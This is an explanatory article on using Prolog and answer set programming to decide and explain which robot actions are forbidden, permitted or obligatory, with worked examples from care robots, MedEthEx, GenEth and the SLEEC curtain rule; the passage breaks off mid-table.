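# Deciding and explaining which robot actions are permissible with logic programming

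## Logic programs and the idea of a forbidden action

In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Since the 2000s, researchers in machine ethics (the field that tries to equip machines to choose acceptable actions) have used logic programming to decide whether a robot may, must or must not do something. Suppose an undressed user asks a care robot to open the curtains. A logic program can decide whether the robot may do so by applying written rules about privacy and distress. Anyone can then check which rules produced the verdict, although this does not establish whether the rules are good.

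Most work in this area uses Prolog or answer set programming (ASP). Alain Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel created Prolog in Marseille around 1972. A Prolog program answers a question by working backwards from it to known facts. ASP is based on a definition that Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz published in 1988, and its solvers compute whole consistent sets of conclusions. The two languages have nearly the same notation, and short programs often run in both.

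### Facts, clauses and queries

Here is a complete program for a robot that serves drinks:

```
child(mia).
hot(tea).
harmful(give(Item, Person)) :- hot(Item), child(Person).
forbidden(Action) :- harmful(Action).
```

Each line is a clause. The first two are facts, which state that Mia is a child and that the tea is hot. The other two are rules, each with a head before the `:-` sign and a body after it. The sign means "if" and a comma means "and", so by the third line, giving an item to a person is harmful if the item is hot and the person is a child. Names that begin with a capital letter are variables. A rule with variables stands for all the rules obtained by replacing the variables with particular names.

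The term `give(tea, mia)` names an action and is neither true nor false, whereas `harmful(give(tea, mia))` is a statement about that action and can be either. Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner (2026), in *Answer Set Programming*, make the same distinction with `father(gb)`, which refers to a man without claiming anything about him. Because actions have names, a program can derive conclusions about an action that no robot has yet performed.

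To get the verdict, somebody poses a query, here `?- forbidden(give(tea, mia)).` Prolog treats the query as a goal:

1. It searches for a clause whose head matches the goal. The fourth clause does, with `Action` standing for `give(tea, mia)`, so the goal becomes `harmful(give(tea, mia))`.
2. The head of the third clause matches that, with `Item` as `tea` and `Person` as `mia`. Its body supplies two new goals, `hot(tea)` and `child(mia)`.
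3. Both match facts, which have no body and leave nothing more to prove. Prolog answers yes.

The steps form an argument when read in reverse order: Mia is a child and the tea is hot, so giving her the tea is harmful and therefore forbidden.

Queries can contain variables too. The query `?- forbidden(give(tea, Who)).` yields `Who = mia`. When several clauses match a goal, Prolog tries them in order, and if one fails it goes back and tries the next. Order can therefore affect more than it should. Eiter and colleagues show a four-clause program for reversing lists in which swapping two conditions inside one clause makes a query run forever, even though the two versions are logically equivalent.

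### Two kinds of "not"

Suppose the program must also list what the robot may do. A natural clause is:

```
permitted(A) :- action(A), not forbidden(A).
```

The `not` (written `\+` in Prolog) is negation as failure, which means that `not forbidden(A)` holds when the attempt to prove `forbidden(A)` fails. If we add the fact `action(give(tea, omar))` to the program, giving Omar the tea is permitted, because nothing in the program implies that he is a child and so the action can't be proved forbidden. The result is the same if Omar is a child but nobody recorded that in the database.

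The condition `action(A)` is necessary, though it looks redundant. Without it, the query `?- permitted(A).` makes Prolog search for anything that is forbidden. The search succeeds because of Mia, so its negation fails and Prolog reports that nothing is permitted. ASP solvers reject the shortened clause.

Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added a second negation because ordinary logic programs could not deal directly with incomplete information. Strong negation, `-p`, holds only if some fact or rule establishes that `p` is false. Eiter and colleagues credit the standard illustration to the AI pioneer John McCarthy. An agent stands at a railway crossing. With `cross :- not train.` it crosses whenever it has no evidence of a train. With `cross :- -train.` it crosses only on evidence that there is no train. Gomez Alvarez, in *Problem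 Solving and Search in Artificial Intelligence*, works through small variations on the pair, listing the answer sets of each, that is, the consistent sets of conclusions that the program supports:

| Program | Answer sets |
|---|---|
| `cross :- not train.` | one: {cross} |
| `cross :- -train.` | one, with nothing in it |
| `cross :- -train.` `-train.` | one: {cross, -train} |
| `cross :- -train.` `-train :- not train.` | one: {cross, -train} |
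| `cross :- -train.` `-train :- not train.` `-cross.` | none |

The program in the second row is consistent, but nothing follows from it, so its answer set is empty and the agent stays where it is. The program in the fourth row has an added clause that treats the train as definitely absent when there is no evidence of it, which removes all the caution that strong negation had provided. The last program leads to both `cross` and `-cross`, so it has no answer set.

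### Several answer sets, or none

To test whether a set of statements is an answer set, we first delete every clause whose body contains `not p` for some `p` in the set, then remove the remaining `not` conditions from the other clauses. The resulting program has no negation as failure and has exactly one smallest set of consequences. The original set is an answer set if it equals this set of consequences and does not contain both a statement and its strong negation.

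Try the test on two clauses that each depend on the failure of the other:

```
do(give(tea, mia)) :- not do(wait).
do(wait) :- not do(give(tea, mia)).
```

If we guess that the robot waits, the first clause is removed and the second loses its condition, leaving the fact `do(wait)`, which matches the guess. Guessing that the robot gives Mia the tea works equally well. Guessing both actions fails because both clauses are removed and neither action can be derived, while guessing neither fails because both clauses become facts. The program therefore has two answer sets, one for each course of action. Prolog cannot handle this program because checking whether the robot waits requires checking whether it gives the tea, which requires checking again whether it waits, so the search never ends. ASP programmers write such loops deliberately to represent the available options. A statement that may be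 assumed in this way is called an abducible.

A clause can also require its own conclusion to be false. For example, `do(wait) :- not do(wait).` has no answer set. If we assume the robot waits, the clause no longer applies, and nothing else supports waiting. If we assume it doesn't wait, the clause concludes that it does. Eiter and colleagues point out that adding one clause of this form to any program, with a name not used elsewhere in the program, leaves the whole program without answer sets.

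Integrity constraints put that destructive power to use. A constraint is a clause without a head:

```
:- do(A), forbidden(A).
```

The constraint rules out every answer set in which the robot does something forbidden. It is in effect shorthand for a self-undermining clause that operates only when the body is true. Adding it to the serving program and the two-way choice above leaves one answer set, in which the robot waits.

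Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, state that Prolog and ASP coincide when the program has no constraints and no cycles through negation. A program is stratified if its statements fall into layers, so that the solver can finish computing a layer before any clause in a higher one applies `not` to it. Eiter and colleagues prove the matching result for ASP, that a stratified program has exactly one answer set. Prolog reaches the same conclusions if its search ends, which depends on the order of the conditions, as the list-reversing program shows. The form of the answer still differs. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019) contrasts traditional logic programming, where a solution consists of values for the variables in a query, with ASP, where the answer sets are the solutions.

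The curtains rule is a real case of agreement. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives it in both languages; the heart of the ASP version is two clauses, shown here with full words in place of its one-letter names (`asks(User, Request)` means that the user asks for the thing requested):

```
obligatory(Request) :- asks(User, Request), dressed(User).
obligatory(Request) :- asks(User, Request), highly_distressed(User), not dressed(User).
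```

In the test case, the user is highly distressed and no fact records that the user is dressed. The ASP solver clingo returns a single answer set, which contains the obligation to open the curtains. The program has no cycle through `not`, so it can have only one answer set.

When a program has several answer sets, a convention is needed for deciding whether an action is forbidden. Cautious reasoning accepts a statement if it is true in every answer set, and brave reasoning accepts it if it is true in at least one. Despite the names, a designer who wants a careful robot should use brave reasoning about `forbidden`, so that the robot refrains from an action if even one answer set contains the prohibition. Cycles also add computing time. Once particular names have replaced the variables, a solver can handle a stratified program in linear time, but deciding whether an arbitrary program has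 any answer set is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take very long in the worst case.

### Forbidden, permitted, obligatory

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with duty and permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) defines "forbidden" and "permitted" in terms of "obligatory". If O p means "it is obligatory that p", then p is forbidden when O(not p) holds and permitted when it does not. The definitions could start from any of the three notions. If they start from "forbidden", which is usually more convenient for a robot, an action is permitted when it is not forbidden, and obligatory when not doing it is forbidden.

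The permitted actions therefore include the obligatory ones. Those that are permitted but not obligatory are optional, and every action is exactly one of obligatory, optional or forbidden. Given the definitions, the encyclopedia shows that this three-way division is equivalent to the principle that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. Standard deontic logic takes the principle as an axiom, but a robot with rules from a hospital, a manufacturer and a family may find the same action both required by one rule and forbidden by another.

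Making a robot cautious enough to do nothing prevents wrongdoing only when no action is obligatory. *Philosophy, Computing, and Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture notes, observes that a machine that takes no actions, such as a toaster, never acts wrongly. But if a rule requires a robot to call for help when someone falls, the robot breaks that rule by standing still.

The translation into clauses also changes the meaning of "not forbidden". In logic, it means that no prohibition applies. In the clause for `permitted(A)` above, it means that the program found no proof of a prohibition. This is weak permission, as opposed to the strong permission that a rule expressly grants.

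### Two ways to write a prohibition

Agents break obligations, and forbidden things happen. In this respect duty differs from necessity, and the programmer has to decide whether the program should be able to represent a forbidden action that somebody performs anyway. The decision shows up in the choice between these two clauses:

```
forbidden(give(I, P)) :- hot(I), child(P).
:- do(give(I, P)), hot(I), child(P).
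```

A rule of the first kind derives the conclusion that an action is forbidden, but another clause or piece of software has to act on that conclusion to stop the robot. Other rules can also use the conclusion. `forbidden(give(tea, mia))` can appear in the same answer set as `do(give(tea, mia))`, so anyone reviewing an accident can see that the action was both done and forbidden. This style is still in use. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on norms for agents that learn from reward, writes a prohibition with an exception as "p is forbidden if q cannot be shown".

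The second clause leaves no verdict behind. It removes courses of action. The lecture notes illustrate the idea with the footbridge version of the trolley problem, in which a bystander could stop a runaway trolley from killing five people by pushing a large man onto the track. A "public safety machine" notices the danger and must respond. Working backwards, it finds two ways to respond: ignore the danger, or save the five by throwing the man. It then works forwards from the second plan to its consequences, one of which is that the machine kills an innocent bystander. A prohibition with the conclusion "false" covers that case, so the machine drops the plan and ignores the danger. (The notes simply assume that pushing is wrong. They remark that hedonistic utilitarianism would seem to require it, and that the deepest difficulty may lie in philosophy rather than engineering.)

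The idea predates machine ethics and goes back at least to 1989, when Kowalski examined a provision of the British Nationality Act in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*. Under this provision, the Secretary of State may not deprive a person of citizenship unless satisfied that the person's remaining a citizen is not conducive to the public good. If a programmer writes this as an ordinary rule, "the minister is satisfied if the minister deprives", the program concludes from any deprivation that the minister must have been satisfied, so it never detects a violation. If the programmer writes it as a constraint, the program flags any deprivation made without the minister being satisfied. Kowalski also showed that a programmer can often eliminate the constraint by adding its condition to every rule that allows deprivation. The result runs as a plain logic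 program, but the separate constraint stays closer to the wording of the law.

Kowalski also noticed that a constraint excludes a combination without specifying which part of it should change. The Act's wording makes clear that the minister should refrain from deprivation rather than revise an opinion about the public good. The serving robot has the same problem if `hot(tea)` is an abducible, because the solver can then satisfy the constraint by assuming that the tea is cold, and the robot can hand it to Mia. In such a program, the solver should be able to choose only the robot's actions, not the facts about the world.

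*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) makes the widest use of constraints, applying them to every kind of norm. The obligation that p becomes `:- not p.`, and the prohibition of p becomes `:- not -p.`, which requires p to be explicitly false. Gupta and colleagues argue that norms are neither true nor false, so a norm should restrict which worlds are acceptable and should not appear among the statements that hold in them. Constraints suit this view because they can check conclusions but never add any.

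That purity causes a problem in one of their examples, the norm that if a hazmat suit is obligatory and the alarm sounds, evacuation is obligatory. Their program has no statement "a suit is obligatory" for a second rule to refer to, so the encoding uses "the suit is on" instead: `:- hazmat, alarm, not evacuate.` As a result, someone who happens to be wearing a suit in a safe area also has to evacuate when the alarm sounds. Deriving `obligatory(hazmat)` as a conclusion avoids this problem.

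If a robot must both act permissibly and explain its decisions, it seems best to derive `forbidden(A)` from the detailed rules and add the single constraint `:- do(A), forbidden(A).` to enforce them all. This still fails when every option is forbidden, because the solver finds no answer set and the robot has neither an action to take nor an explanation to give.

### Why machine ethics took up logic programming

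Dyoub and colleagues give general reasons for using logic programming to represent ethical rules. People who did not write the rules can still read them. Most ethical rules are defaults with exceptions, which negation as failure handles directly because a new fact can withdraw an earlier conclusion. Ethicists already state theories and dilemmas in declarative form. A logic program can explain a verdict by showing the clauses it used, whereas explaining a statistical model's verdict usually requires a second, approximate model. Programs can also learn such clauses from a small number of examples.

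Dyoub and colleagues argue this point but do not test it experimentally. The most direct evidence they cite is a 2018 study of comprehension by Stephen Muggleton and others. In that study, people who could not work out a relational concept from the data could apply it correctly once they had the definition produced by a logic-learning system. The study did not involve ethics. Dyoub and colleagues concede that experts can hardly write detailed rules for every situation, and that words such as "honesty" change meaning with context.

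A program can also be hard to predict even when its clauses are readable. Eiter and colleagues give a four-clause example with a single answer set, {a, b}. Adding `a` as a fact, although the program already implied it, creates a second answer set, {a, c}, so `b` is no longer certain. A robot that stored its own conclusions to save time could therefore change its later verdicts. This cannot happen in stratified programs, which have no cycles through `not`. That is a good reason to keep such cycles out of the rules and use them only for the choice of actions.

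The main lines of work deal with different parts of moral reasoning. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya model permissibility, including the doctrine that a harm may be acceptable as a side effect but not as a means. Fiona Berreby, Gauvain Bourgne and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia use ASP to weigh the good and bad consequences of actions. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) gives an ASP program for determining what caused what. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson learn from cases which duty should prevail, and Marek Sergot uses imperatives that can override one another. Nicolas Cointe, Grégory Bonnet and Olivier Boissier build agents that judge other agents' conduct as well as their own.

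## Where the rules come from

A solver can work out that giving Mia the tea is forbidden, but somebody has to supply the rule about children and hot drinks. Designers can ask the people the robot will affect, have a program learn from cases that experts have judged, or translate existing codes and policies.

### Asking the people affected

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, set out a procedure for eliciting what they call SLEEC rules: social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural rules for one machine in one setting. Their example is a robot that helps people to dress at home. It has cameras and voice recognition, it can work the lights and curtains, and it can call a remote support team. Users, carers, clinicians, lawyers, ethicists and developers take part in a loop of five stages:

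1. They pick the general principles that matter in this setting. The starting list is the seven duties of the philosopher W. D. Ross (keeping promises, making amends, gratitude, justice, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself), to which they add principles from law, professional codes and the user's culture. For the dressing robot, the principles include autonomy, privacy, doing good and avoiding harm.
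2. They replace each principle with something that a robot can act on. Asking for consent, for instance, stands in for respecting autonomy. Then they go through the robot's capabilities one by one, asking which principles each could serve or damage, and draft a rule wherever they find a connection.
3. They look for ways in which each draft rule could damage some other principle.
4. Where two principles pull apart, they decide which matters more in this setting and add an exception, beginning with "unless".
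5. They note whether the amended rule helps or hurts each principle, and how badly, and go back to stage 3, since an exception can cause trouble of its own.

One draft rule allows the robot to video call the support team only if the user is fully dressed. Calling the team when the user is distressed can help avoid psychological harm, but video could show the user half dressed. The robot can still make a voice call. Another concern arises at stage 3, because the robot may detect distress with software that reads emotions from faces and voices. The European Union's AI Act, still a proposal in 2022, would require the operator to tell people about such software. The group therefore adds a rule that the robot must inform the user when it uses emotion recognition to detect distress. The group arrived at the previous section's curtain rule through the same loop.

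The second stage is the most useful to a programmer. Roboticists take part, so the rules refer to things the robot can sense and do. The discussion can also show that the robot needs a sensor it doesn't have.

Townsend and colleagues think the list of exceptions can never be complete, and they advise stopping when another round would add no confidence in the rule. They think consultation makes the rules legitimate, and that where people still disagree, the group should say so and adopt a policy for that case. Stage 4 is the weak point because the principles have no fixed ranking. The choice between privacy and distress therefore depends on the judgement of whoever attended, and a second group might choose differently. The paper is a proof of concept and doesn't measure how often that would happen.

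In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman (2025) develop rules for a care robot that gives out medication. Respecting the patient's autonomy conflicts with preventing harm, and the right action depends on whether the medicine is critical and how urgently the patient needs it. With input from stakeholders, they lay out the decision step by step in a diagram called a decision ladder, then use the diagram to write rules with exceptions. These rules are in English, so somebody has to translate them into clauses before software can check them for conflicts and redundancies.

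### Learning from judged cases

People can be sure about a case without being able to state the rule behind their verdict. Inductive logic programming (ILP) starts from the verdicts. The programmer supplies positive examples, for which a given statement is true, negative examples, for which it is false, and any background knowledge. The system then searches for clauses that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

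Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, took up ILP because of a gap in Ross's theory. Ross held that any of his duties can give way to a stronger one, but he offered only intuition for telling which is stronger in a given case. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) object that relying on intuition lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing. Their program MedEthEx uses cases on which ethicists agree to learn how to settle conflicts between duties.

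MedEthEx handles a single dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action gets a score between −2 (a serious violation) and +2 (full satisfaction) on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Accepting scores +2 on autonomy if the worker believes the decision is fully the patient's own, and +1 if the worker doubts it, perhaps because the patient is misinformed or depressed. Trying again always scores −1. The program learned from four cases, with scores listed in the order harm, good, autonomy:

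| The refusal | Try again | Accept | Right action | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing religious objection to a life-saving antibiotic | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 2) | accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
| False rumours about a drug that only eases symptoms | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | accept | (0, −2, 2) |
| Patient with incurable cancer believes the cancer is gone and refuses chemotherapy worth a few months | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | try again | (2, 2, −2) |
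| Depressed patient refuses simple surgery that could transform daily life | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | try again | (0, 4, −2) |

Swapping the two actions in each row gives four negative examples. From these eight examples MedEthEx learned when one action supersedes another, that is, when it is ethically preferable. Written as clauses, with `H`, `G` and `R` for the first action's lead over the second on harm, good and respect for autonomy, the result is:

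```
supersedes(A1, A2) :- lead(A1, A2, H, G, R), R >= 3.
supersedes(A1, A2) :- lead(A1, A2, H, G, R), H >= -1, G >= -3, R >= -1.
supersedes(A1, A2) :- lead(A1, A2, H, G, R), H >= 1, R >= -2.
supersedes(A1, A2) :- lead(A1, A2, H, G, R), G >= 3, R >= -2.
```

A patient who is not in the table believes a false rumour and so refuses a drug that would prevent severe harm but not otherwise improve her life. Trying again scores (2, 0, −1) and accepting her refusal scores (−2, 0, 1), so trying again leads by (4, 0, −2). This satisfies the third clause, since 4 is at least 1 and −2 is at least −2. The lead in the other direction is (−4, 0, 2), which satisfies no clause, so the worker should try again. If she understood the facts and still refused, accepting would score one point higher on autonomy. Its lead would become (−4, 0, 3), which satisfies the first clause, while trying again would trail by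 3 on autonomy and satisfy no clause. The worker should then accept her refusal.

Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy make 18 possible cases. The clauses learned from four of them cover the other 14. Anderson and colleagues express the principle in English as a rule to challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would do any harm or forgo a great benefit. They took the correct answers from a textbook by two bioethicists and from the ethicist on their team.

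No weighted sum of the duties can make a fully autonomous refusal win outright and also give the table's other verdicts. Dyoub and colleagues describe MedEthEx as using such a sum, but the 2006 paper rejects that approach, and two rows of the table show why. Let h, g and r be positive weights for harm, good and autonomy. The religious refusal requires 3r to exceed 4h + 4g. The cancer case requires 2h + 2g to exceed 2r, so 4h + 4g must exceed 4r. Then 3r would have to exceed 4r, which is impossible.

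The clauses can contradict each other outside the dilemma they were learned from, though. In all 18 cases, the action that prevents harm is also the one that does good. Suppose that in another dilemma, one action scores 2 higher on preventing harm and 4 lower on doing good, with autonomy equal. The third clause makes that action preferable, but the fourth makes the other action preferable. Anderson and colleagues planned to test the principle on more dilemmas involving the same duties, and without more training it would contradict itself on any with this pattern of scores.

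EthEl, an eldercare system that reminds patients to take their medication, uses the same method to decide whether to tell an overseer when they refuse. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a more general tool. An ethicist enters a dilemma and cases of it, and the program builds up the list of duties and the scales as it goes. The main example is a car that can take control from its driver.

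In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should leave the driver in control. Leaving the driver in control and taking over differ only on respect for the driver's autonomy, by 2 points. GenEth starts with a principle that prefers every action to every other, then raises the minimum lead required on each duty until the reversed case no longer passes. The reversed case has a lead of −2 on autonomy, so requiring at least −1 is enough to exclude it.

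In the second case, the driver is drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. The car should take control, which gains 2 points on lane keeping and loses 2 on autonomy. Leaving the driver in control, the wrong answer, still passes the existing test. GenEth therefore adds a condition to that test that an action must lead by at least −1 on lane keeping. The revised test rejects the wrong answer but doesn't accept the right one, so GenEth adds a second clause, by which an action is preferable if it leads by at least 1 on lane keeping.

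If the ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, GenEth detects the contradiction. If both verdicts are right, the cases must differ in some way that the scores don't capture, and the ethicist has to add a duty or a finer scale. Six driving cases produced a principle with five clauses. Under one of them, a lead of 1 on lane keeping is still enough, whatever the other scores. So if a driver swerves out of the lane to miss a pedestrian, taking control to hold the lane supersedes letting the driver swerve, but another clause gives the opposite result because letting the driver swerve leads on preventing harm. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases can't cover everything and expect more cases to refine the principle.

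In a 2014 test of GenEth, five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their answers matched those of the learned principles 123 times out of 140, or 88%, and a majority agreed with the system on every question. But 60% of the questions were training cases, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%. Disagreement was greatest over refused treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx had started from. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, ran the approach on a simulated and a physical robot.

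Scores from −2 to +2 aren't essential to learning from cases. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* describes a customer-service chatbot whose trainer enters sample answers, states facts about each and labels it ethical or unethical. An ILP system called ILED revises its clauses after each case. The first sample answer calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, with no evidence, and the trainer labels it unethical. ILED's first guess is far too broad, namely that every answer is unethical. An acceptable answer, backed by evidence, forces it to add a condition. After two more cases it has two clauses, shown here with simplified names:

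```
unethical(X) :- answer(X), no_evidence(X).
unethical(X) :- answer(X), spreads_false_belief(X).
```

The trainer had also meant to teach that playing on customers' fear is wrong. The program had a term for exploiting emotions, but the only unethical answer that did so also spread a false belief, and the trainer labelled the fourth case acceptable even though it exploited emotions. ILED therefore learned that spreading a false belief is unethical, but not that exploiting emotions is. The learned clauses are easy to read, so a supervisor could notice the omission. The experiment was preliminary, used few examples, and has no accuracy figure.

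### Verdicts without reasons

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), Hooker and Kim criticize the Andersons' method for starting from intuitions. They write that an intuition isn't an argument, and that experiments have found that morally irrelevant details can sway people's intuitions. The Andersons had appealed to the expertise of people who think long and deeply about ethics. Hooker and Kim answer that professionals do no better than anyone else, but they offer little support for this. They concede in a footnote that the review they cite is about whether ethicists live up to their beliefs and doesn't directly study how well ethicists judge cases.

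Hooker and Kim's medication example is more damaging. A patient declines a drug that would make her a little more comfortable, and the system can either notify the overseer or not. On the Andersons' approach, as Hooker and Kim reconstruct it, notifying scores (0, 1, −2) and not notifying scores (0, −1, 2), so the system should not notify. Hooker and Kim argue that notifying doesn't violate the patient's autonomy, even if she dislikes it. Violating someone's autonomy means interfering with what that person plans to do, and telling the overseer doesn't stop her from doing anything. If they are right, both autonomy scores should be zero, and the system should notify because of the benefit alone. An ILP system could never discover such an error, because it takes the scores as input and will find clauses that fit mistaken scores as readily as correct ones.

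They would derive rules from tests on the reasons for acting. An agent must be able to believe that the reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted on them. The action must not interfere with other people's coherent plans, and it must do at least as much good as any alternative that passes the first two tests. Suppose that notifying would cost the patient some privileges that she means to use. Then, on their analysis, the system may notify only if she agreed to this beforehand, which as a clause is roughly:

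```
notify(P) :- consented(P), not took_medication(P).
```

The system can give the reason for this rule, which is that a patient who knowingly agreed cannot coherently plan to refuse the drug and keep the privileges. Hooker and Kim accept that people still have to establish the facts and decide what it's rational to believe about them.

Another of Hooker and Kim's objections fails because it assumes that the system adds up scores. In their example, a company could please ten thousand shareholders by having an innocent manager jailed, and they argue that the Andersons would have to score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001 to prevent it. But in MedEthEx, an action that leads by 3 on autonomy is preferred whatever the scores on the other duties. The example does raise a related problem. Anderson and colleagues count the number of people affected as part of how far an action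 satisfies a duty, but don't explain how ten thousand people fit on a scale that ends at 2.

The Andersons' earlier papers reply to much of this. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines shouldn't make decisions where ethicists really disagree, and that people will agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. Hooker and Kim object that a machine may be unable to abstain, since doing nothing is also a choice. Each view fits some machines. MedEthEx can leave the decision to the person it advises, but a car approaching a pedestrian can't hand the decision to someone else.

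The Andersons answer the charge that intuitions come without reasons by saying that the learned principle supplies the reasons. A system can cite the clause that decided a case, then the training cases behind the clause, and argue by analogy. They also treat the principle as provisional, to be tested against new cases and revised. This is a fair reply for the clauses, because "the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would do harm" is a reason, but it doesn't justify the scores. Notifying counts as −2 on autonomy because an ethicist thought so. A designer who wants to learn from cases could meet most of the objection by having the ethicists write down a reason for each score and dropping any case with a score that nobody can defend.

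### Translating written codes

Hospitals, professional bodies and companies already have written policies that have gone through some approval process. Many are too general to translate, which is why Dyoub and colleagues turned to learning for the customer-service chatbot. Detailed rules are more suitable but still need preparation. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, the translation starts with a list of every elementary statement in the rule, divided into those that the robot senses and those that express an obligation to act. At this stage, the program may need two terms for one word. In the curtain rule, "tells" means "asks" when the user tells the robot to do something, but "says" when the robot tells the user something.

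A language model can produce a draft of the clauses from the text, which removes most of the typing. The solver will reject a draft with faulty syntax, but it can't detect a well-formed clause that means something else. The MedEthEx principle makes a good test piece, because its correct verdicts are known. Suppose that a draft reads:

```
challenge(P) :- not autonomous(P), harm_if_accepted(P).
challenge(P) :- great_benefit_lost(P).
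```

The English rule applies "isn't fully autonomous" to both halves, but the draft applies it only to the first. The program still runs and gives the right answer on three of the four training cases, but in the fourth it wrongly has the health worker press the religious patient to take the antibiotic. Judged cases are therefore worth collecting even if a team doesn't plan to learn rules from them. A team can also measure a language model's error rate by running its draft and an expert's program on the same cases and counting the verdicts that differ. This is more meaningful than counting the drafts that run, which would have included this one as a success.

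Two drafts of a rule can differ without either being wrong. With `not autonomous(P)`, a patient whose state of mind nobody has assessed counts as not autonomous, and the health worker may challenge the refusal. With strong negation, `-autonomous(P)`, the worker accepts the refusal until somebody finds that the patient's judgement is impaired. The English sentence fits both. A language model will pick one without being asked, so the people responsible for the policy need to know that both readings were possible.

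## Writing a rule as clauses and choosing the defaults

The elicitation procedure in the last section produced the dressing robot's curtain rule, which is short enough to follow from English to a verdict. When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it should open them unless the user is undressed. If the user is undressed, the robot should keep them closed and explain why, unless the user is also highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

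### Sensed statements and obligations

For this rule, *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* lists three elementary statements that the robot senses (whether the user has asked, is dressed, and is highly distressed) and three that are obligations (to open the curtains, to leave them closed, and to say why). Sensors supply the first group to the program as facts, and the clauses derive the second. If a programmer used one term for both "the curtains are open" and "the robot should open the curtains", the robot would treat the curtains as already open as soon as it had a duty to open them.

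The sensed statements are also of different kinds, which matters when a sensor fails. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a formal language for SLEEC rules that separates events, which happen at an instant, from measures, which have a value whenever the robot reads them. A request is an event, while clothing and distress are measures.

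### What "unless" means

The paper on the curtain rule argues that "A unless B" allows both A and B to be true, so it is not an exclusive "or". In the paper's example, Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome. This means that she attends if she isn't in Rome. It may also suggest that she doesn't attend if she is in Rome, but a speaker could add, without contradiction, that she may join remotely from there. By a test due to the philosopher Paul Grice, a conclusion that the speaker can cancel in this way is not part of the sentence's meaning.

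The curtain rule contains such a cancellation. "Open the curtains unless the user is undressed" suggests that they stay closed for every undressed user, but the exception for distress cancels that suggestion. Under the exclusive reading, the first part of the rule would require closed curtains for a user who is undressed and distressed, while the exception would require open ones.

The paper therefore follows the logician W. V. O. Quine and reads "A unless B" as "if not B, then A". This is equivalent to the inclusive "A or B", so, oddly, A and B can be swapped without changing the meaning. The phrase "in which case C" adds the missing condition, "if B, then C", and A and B can then no longer be swapped.

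Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, object to the inclusive "or". They argue that it becomes inconsistent when a rule has several exceptions, because "p or q or r" isn't equivalent to "p or q, and p or r". They prefer a chain of tests: if the user is dressed, open the curtains; otherwise, if the user isn't highly distressed, leave them closed; otherwise open them. That chain gives the right verdicts. Their objection applies to an "unless" with no alternative action, though, whereas SLEEC rules specify what to do whether or not each exception holds. Their general template is also less safe than their example, because it turns "when c0 then a0, unless c1 in which case a1" into "if c0 then a0, else if c1 then a1". If c0 is the user's request, a robot that follows the template opens the curtains whenever somebody asks, without checking the exceptions. The curtain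 example avoids this only because it leaves out the request and tests for clothing first.

### From the pattern to the clauses

A rule with two exceptions can have the form "if c0 then o0, unless c1, in which case o1, unless c2, in which case o2." Translating it takes four steps.

1. Attach each exception to the obligation just before it. This gives "if c0, then (o0 unless c1, in which case (o1 unless c2, in which case o2))".
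2. Replace the inner exception with its two halves, "if not c2, then o1" and "if c2, then o2".
3. Do the same with the outer one. If c1 is false, o0 applies, and if c1 is true, the two halves from step 2 apply.
4. Merge the stacked conditions, so that "if c0, then if not c1, then o0" becomes "if c0 and not c1, then o0".

The result is three clauses:

```
o0 :- c0, not c1.
o1 :- c0, c1, not c2.
o2 :- c0, c1, c2.
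```

Whenever c0 is true, exactly one of the three bodies is true. Each further exception adds a clause that repeats all the earlier conditions, so the translation's length grows with the square of the rule's length.

For the curtains, c0 is the request, c1 is "not dressed" and c2 is "highly distressed". The double negative in the first clause reduces to `dressed`. The middle obligation has two parts, to leave the curtains closed and to explain, so it takes two clauses. With full words in place of the paper's one-letter names, and `forbidden` for an obligation not to do something, the program is:

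```
obligatory(open(curtains)) :- asks(U, open(curtains)), dressed(U).
obligatory(open(curtains)) :- asks(U, open(curtains)),
    not dressed(U), highly_distressed(U).
forbidden(open(curtains)) :- asks(U, open(curtains)),
    not dressed(U), not highly_distressed(U).
obligatory(explain(U)) :- asks(U, open(curtains)),
    not dressed(U), not highly_distressed(U).
```

Suppose that a user called Ada asks, which adds the fact `asks(ada, open(curtains))`. The program has one answer set for each combination of the other two facts:

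| Ada is dressed | Ada is highly distressed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | open the curtains |
| yes | yes | open the curtains |
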